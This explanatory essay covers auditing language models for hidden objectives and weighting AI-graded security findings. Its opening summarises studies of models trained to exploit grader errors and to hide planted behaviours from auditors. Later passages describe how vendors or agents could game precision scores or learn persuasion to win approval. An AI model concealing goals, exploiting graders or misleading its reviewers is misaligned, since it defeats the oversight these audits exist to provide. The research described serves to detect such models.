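In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in its training, even by exploiting their errors. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data. A few months later, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave AI agents the same task. The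 agents identified the goal in 13% of single investigations. Combining many investigations raised this to 42%, so they still missed the goal more often than they found it.

Those results were for one model with one hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, and trained them not to confess. They also built an investigator agent and compared its success rate with different sets of tools to measure how useful each tool was. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation.

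The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. More thorough training against confessing made the audits harder still. So a company has no single recall figure to put into the formula. To choose one, it would need to know which kind of planted behaviour most resembles behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training, and the benchmark can't show that.

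The test models need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a November 2026 paper on a new auditing method, screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. The researchers set both criteria in advance, and only seven of the 13 models passed.

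This can bias recall figures in either direction. If an agent gives a clean report on one of the six models that failed, a benchmark would count it as a miss, although the agent may be right that the model rarely misbehaves. Leaving out those six avoids the problem but removes the faintest behaviours, which are probably the hardest to find. The new method worked on all seven models that passed. As with the seven past flaws in Windows, a perfect score on seven is compatible with a true success rate of 65%, and this score covers only behaviours that are easy to trigger.

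### Assurance cases

In the first section's example, an auditor checked 10,000 of a refund agent's actions and found them all in the log. By the same calculation as for the 21 planted flaws, up to about 0.03% of actions could be missing from the log without making that result surprising. If the agent takes a million actions a year, that is up to about 300 unlogged actions a year.

To support a stronger claim, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system has a stated property. (When the property is safety, they call it a safety case.) It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the refund agent, the smaller claims might be:

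1. The agent can act only through one component. The evidence is a list of its permissions and a failed attempt to get around the component.
2. The component writes the log entry before it acts. The evidence is a review of its code, or a formal proof.
3. If the log is unavailable, the component refuses to act. The evidence is a test in which somebody switches the logging service off.
4. Nobody can delete entries unnoticed. The evidence is the log's storage settings.

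An audit agent could supply much of this evidence, and each claim could have its own probability. The 10,000 logged actions are evidence for the second claim but not the third, because the logging service may have been running the whole time. The whole argument can be no more likely to hold than its weakest claim. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 81%.

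That figure still leaves out anything the argument's writers didn't consider, such as an old administrator account that lets the agent issue refunds directly. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed formal methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their supporters usually offered an illustrative example instead of evidence that the numbers were right. The 81% is therefore more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether the system is safe enough.

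Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight appeared in the section on agreement, raises the more basic objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades with a clean record. An audit agent told to confirm that a system is safe could make the same mistake, so it is better to assign a second agent to look for ways each claim could be false.

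### Levels of assurance

Some standards summarise confidence as a level. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has seven levels. At level 1, evaluators test whether the product's functions work as described, and at level 7 they also require a formally verified design. The level describes how much work the evaluators did, not the probability that the product is free of flaws. Nobody can convert a level into that probability without knowing how often products at that level later turned out to have flaws.

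A level also applies only to the claims that were evaluated. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received level 4 in October 2002, and less than a year later the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The certificate was still accurate, because the requirements behind it assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile, and were meant to protect against accidental or casual attempts to get past the system's security. Level 4 was not a general rating of how secure Windows was on the open internet.

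Safety engineers use the levels in the standard IEC 61508, which are easier to interpret than the Common Criteria levels because they correspond to failure rates. A system that works continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at safety integrity level 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at level 4. These targets are very hard to verify by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets even the level 1 target would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure, and level 4 would take about 34,000 years. Engineers therefore rely largely on following the prescribed design methods. Critics object that this shows how carefully people worked but doesn't establish that the system meets the failure rate the level requires.

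## How readers should weight graded findings

An accurate grade helps only if it leads people to better decisions. A maintainer might trust a high grade so much that they don't check the finding, or see so many false alarms that they stop reading the reports. Researchers and software companies have studied both problems, mostly with simpler tools than audit agents.

### Whether confidence scores improve decisions

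In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether various adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a model's predictions, and some also saw its confidence in each one. Those who saw the confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't and so had no better answer when they doubted a prediction.

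Maintainers are in a stronger position because they can run a test and often have information the agent lacks, such as how the clinic's gateway works. A low score can help them see where that information is needed.

Explanations seem to help less than people expect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding an explanation didn't make them more accurate than showing the AI's confidence alone, but it did make them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

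Neither experiment involved security, and the participants had little to lose. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) raises the same concern about its own controlled experiment, since developers may judge AI feedback more carefully when a real project is at risk.

Readers' opinions of an author can also affect how they judge the work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated the quality, readability and security of code in 1,788 reviews in October and November 2025. The author's seniority biased their reviews, but disclosure of AI use did not. A well-known laboratory's name on an audit finding could have a similar effect, and a reader who also allowed for the laboratory's track record would be counting its reputation twice. A triage tool could reduce this risk by showing the evidence before the source's record.

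### What people do after many false alarms

In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students respond to alarms while doing another task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them.

Checking findings wastes effort when nothing shows which ones are more likely to be true. Suppose a maintainer has 100 ungraded findings, of which 25 are true. If they check 25 at random, they will confirm about six. If an agent correctly gives 25 of the findings a 70% chance of being true and the other 75 a 10% chance, the maintainer can check the 25 with the higher grade and expect to confirm 17 or 18.

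Long before AI agents, developers had this problem with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Krispin and Ziv (2026), in *Beyond regex*, write that more than 80% of such tools' security results can be false. Developers also ignore some accurate warnings. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues describe a week in 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix.

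Google later counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers saw it and chose not to act, even if it was technically correct. Developers could click "Not useful" on any warning. If these clicks exceeded 10% for an analyser, Google switched it off until its authors improved it.

The timing of a warning also affects whether developers act on it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that developers fixed almost none of the problems when they were given lists of existing ones, but more than 70% when the same analysis commented on code they were submitting for review. The false positive rate was the same, but during review developers didn't have to remind themselves how old code worked. An audit of a whole program also produces a list of existing problems, so maintainers may neglect even well-graded findings.

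### How length and tone affect trust

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an answer. Participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. When they saw the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

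The questions were general knowledge, so the effect on experienced maintainers may be smaller. A long report could even annoy them into trusting it less. Stenberg complains that every report to curl is now hundreds of lines long, with convoluted and often repetitive explanations, however simple the problem. Human reporters still do much better. Google's Chrome security team also complains, in Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, that the vital facts in these reports are "buried in a pile of AI-generated words".

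Tone can mislead readers the same way length can. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises developers not to confuse an AI's confidence with competence, because AI systems often give wrong answers confidently and with flattery. A probability the agent gives in a separate field is easier to check later than the tone of its prose.

Stenberg wants every report to open with a short paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. A reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. Maintainers could use the paragraph to decide what to test before they read the longer explanation and are perhaps persuaded by it. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, points out that a polished report is often just the agent's summary of its work. The reproducer and the logs may be better evidence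 because they show what the agent did.

### When a finding is worth checking

Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true, *H* the harm that the team would avoid by confirming and fixing it, and *C* the cost of checking. The team pays *C* whether or not the finding is true, but avoids *H* only if it is true. A check is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

A finding is worth checking if its probability is above *C* ÷ *H*, where *C* is the cost of the check and *H* is the cost of the harm it could avoid. If a check costs $100 and could avoid $1,000 of harm, the team should check any finding with a probability above 10%.

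Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive a similar cutoff for analysts who watch a company's network for attacks:

cutoff = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. It is slightly below 10% because the formula includes the cost of an investigation only when the alert is false.

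They tried three cutoffs on a public set of network records, using a simple statistical model to estimate the probability that each record was an attack:

| Cutoff | Missed attacks | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| 9.1%, with calibrated scores | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

No analysts took part in the simulation. The 70% cutoff is an assumption about how cautiously people respond to raw confidence scores, and the researchers had planned an experiment with 40 people but not run it. The low cutoff looks good partly because attacks make up more than half of the dataset's standard test records. Investigating every record would have produced 37,000 false alarms and a total penalty of 37,000, lower than any figure in the table. A second model did better, at 18,777. So the simulation supports the arithmetic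 behind a low cutoff, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see one.

#### Two findings at the clinic

Suppose an agent reports that a clinic's booking program puts the wrong time in reminders after the clocks change, which is a probable but minor fault. It also reports that a stranger may be able to take over the server, which is unlikely but would be very serious.

| | Wrong time in reminders | Server takeover |
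|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 5% |
| Harm avoided if true | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of checking | $200 | $2,000 |
| Probability × harm | $1,800 | $25,000 |
| Harm avoided per dollar of checking | $9.00 | $12.50 |
| Lowest probability worth checking | 10% | 0.4% |

Both findings are worth checking. If the clinic can't check both immediately, it should start with the server, because checking it offers more for each dollar. Sorting the findings by probability would put the reminders first.

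Suppose the agent is badly calibrated and gives the takeover a 1% chance when the evidence justifies 5%. The expected return falls to $2.50 per dollar, so the reminders move to the top of the list. If the agent's estimate were below 0.4%, the clinic would not check the server at all. The same four-point error in the reminders' grade would change their return by only 40 cents.

A grave finding needs a numerical probability even when it is unlikely. The order of the two findings changes when the probability of a takeover is 3.6%, but the American intelligence scale uses "almost no chance" for anything from 1% to 5%, so the clinic couldn't tell from that phrase alone where to start.

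A wrong estimate of the harm can reverse the order just as easily. If a takeover would cost $100,000 instead of $500,000, the return is again $2.50 per dollar. Agents tend to rate severity too high, so the clinic should make its own estimate of the harm.

The clinic can also look for a cheaper first check. Suppose the takeover is possible only if the server accepts outside connections. There is a 20% chance that it does, and finding out costs $50. The clinic would then need the full investigation only one time in five, so the average cost would fall from $2,000 to $450 and the return would rise to about $56 per dollar. The first check would improve the decision more than a slightly more accurate grade would.

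Long reports raise the cost of every check. Contrast Security's estimate from the first section implies that an engineer costs about $72 an hour. If confirming a finding would avoid $100 of harm on average, a one-hour check is worthwhile. If a longer report adds half an hour of reading, the check costs $108 and is no longer worthwhile.

The harm avoided also depends on whether somebody fixes the flaw correctly. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a 2026 benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. AI systems repaired roughly half of them, and the best agent repaired 59%. Every agent failed to repair the same 67. A team that plans to accept an agent's fix without review should therefore expect to avoid less harm, and a team that plans to review the fix should account for the review time.

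### What curl and OpenSSF do

curl's rule since 26 October 2026 that reporters file low- and medium-severity problems in public changes both the cost of checking and the harm. The maintainers sort the public reports with four labels:

| Label | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Possible vulnerability with no verdict yet | Anyone can comment |
| vuln:NONE | No security risk, or less than low severity | The maintainers treat it as an ordinary bug |
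| vuln:LOW | Confirmed vulnerability of low severity | The maintainers fix it and prepare an advisory |
| vuln:MEDIUM | Confirmed vulnerability of medium severity | The maintainers fix it and prepare an advisory |

Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can request a reassessment by giving a convincing reason. The maintainers publish the official vulnerability record only when they release a fixed version.

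Stenberg hopes that outsiders will also help write advisories and check that fixes are complete. But public reporting lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix, a risk the maintainers accept only for less serious flaws. Somebody could also publish a serious flaw believing it was minor, but Stenberg says researchers basically never understate a problem. Reporters who aren't sure how serious a flaw is can still use the private channel. In recent years, the maintainers could quickly rate more than 90% of all submissions below high severity.

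The labels don't include a probability, so a report that is almost certainly right and one that is probably wrong both start as "vuln:ASSESS". They also aren't detailed enough to establish a track record, because "vuln:NONE" covers real bugs as well as false reports. A reader who counted only the vulnerability labels would credit OSS Scanner with five correct findings instead of 41.

In a summary of its guide to AI findings, OpenSSF (2026) recommends using one step to look for vulnerabilities and a separate step to confirm them. An agent that does both at once often finds reasons to dismiss real flaws. But models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests still rejected many true findings when they checked them in separate sessions, so maintainers need to check some of the findings that the second step rejects.

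OpenSSF also advises developers to keep running AI, using several approaches, until it stops finding anything useful. This is a sensible rule for spending money, because another run isn't worthwhile if it and the review would cost more than the expected benefit. The rule is less useful for judging whether any flaws remain, since repeated runs can keep missing the same one.

### How a team can keep score

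A team should record each finding's grade before anyone checks the finding, so that nobody can adjust the grade to fit the verdict. The same record can hold the finding's provenance and, later, separate verdicts on the fault, the vulnerability and the severity.

Random samples of the lower-graded findings let the team estimate how many real flaws it is leaving behind. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 possible access faults:

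| Agent's grade | Findings | Checked | True among those checked | Estimated true in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| 20–79% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Below 20% | 700 | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 109 | 232 |

Half of the checked findings are true, but the estimate for all 1,000 findings is 23%. The lowest grades look accurate, since about 10% of the findings with those grades are true. However, there are so many of these findings that they include about 30% of all the real faults. Whether to check the 630 unchecked findings depends on how much harm this class of fault could do.

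Sampling works less well for the gravest flaws. If a team checks 60 randomly chosen findings and none is true, about 5% of all the findings could still be true. A reported server takeover is worth checking unless the share of true findings is below 0.4%, and showing that would take about 750 checks without a true finding. In such cases, a team is better off looking for a quick test that it can run on every finding.

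#### When the model changes

Track records for AI go out of date quickly. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the security company Semgrep had both agents examine 11 large Python web applications, and only 14% of Claude Code's findings were true. By July 2026, *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, judged that an AI report probably described a real bug, although the stated severity was still often wrong. OSS Scanner was right about 91% of the faults it reported to curl, so a maintainer who still applied the 14% figure to it would underestimate the chance that a finding was real by a factor of more than six.

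A new model version needs a new record, and a few new verdicts should be enough to outweigh the old one. Suppose the old version was right about 180 of 200 findings and the new version gets three of its first ten right. Combining all 210 verdicts gives 87%, which hides the drop from 90% to 30%. If the team counts the old record as only ten verdicts, nine of them true, the estimate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

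Some changes happen without notice. *Beyond the Black Box*, from Pixee, which sells a tool that triages findings, warns that a model may judge the same findings differently after its provider updates it. A team can detect this by regularly retesting the agent on the same set of old cases with known answers. If the verdicts change noticeably, the team can start a new record.

#### Whether the grades help the readers

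The team can also test whether its own people make better decisions with grades. For a month, it could hide the grades on a random half of the less serious findings, then compare how many flaws people confirmed per hour with and without grades.

Asking people whether the grades help would be easier but less reliable. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about trust in AI-written code, cautions that its results are reviewers' stated judgments, not observations of their behavior. Usage records have problems too. *Offloading Score* (2026) reports that time spent, number of interactions and the share of code written by AI gave noisier estimates of people's reliance on AI coding tools than the paper's own measure did.

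### How agents and vendors might respond to scores

Vendors whose sales depend on a score can improve it without improving their audits. Suppose an agent reports 100 possible vulnerabilities and is right about 50. If the vendor has it report 400 unused variables as well, and 396 of those reports are correct, the agent's overall precision rises from 50% to 89%. Separate scores for each class of flaw would show that its precision on vulnerabilities is still 50%.

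A vendor could also raise its precision by withholding every finding with a grade below 90%. The clinic would then never learn of the possible server takeover. To discourage this, a customer could require the vendor to log every candidate finding and its grade before anyone judges the findings. The customer could then check a random sample of those withheld.

Charging for false reports would have a similar drawback. Suppose a project pays $500 for each true finding and keeps a $100 deposit for each false one. A reporter gains on average only if the finding has more than a one-in-six chance of being true:

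100 ÷ (500 + 100) = 17%

The deposit would keep out most invented reports, but it would also keep out a report of a 5% chance of a takeover, which the clinic ought to check. Projects that want reports of unlikely but serious problems would have to waive the deposit for them or pay much more for them.

Some popular measures, such as how often reviewers agree with a tool, don't show how many real flaws the tool missed. Li and Jayaram (2025), in *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers*, report that Semgrep's assistant filters out false alarms before security teams see them, and that users who review its decisions agree more than 96% of the time. But if 40 of 1,000 findings were real, a tool that dismissed all 1,000 would be right 96% of the time and miss every vulnerability. Semgrep's assistant may be far better than that, but to judge it, customers would need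 to know how often it dismisses real problems.

Training an agent to win reviewers' approval also rewards persuasion. If longer explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, the agent may learn to write longer explanations. Scoring it on whether its reproducer works on a clean copy of the software would reduce that incentive.

Customers may also concentrate on closing reports instead of reducing risk. The security firm SRLabs warns that teams do this when AI produces findings faster than people can verify them. If a team judges its engineers by how many reports they close, they have a reason to start with the report about wrong reminder times, because checking the server takes ten times as long and will probably find nothing.
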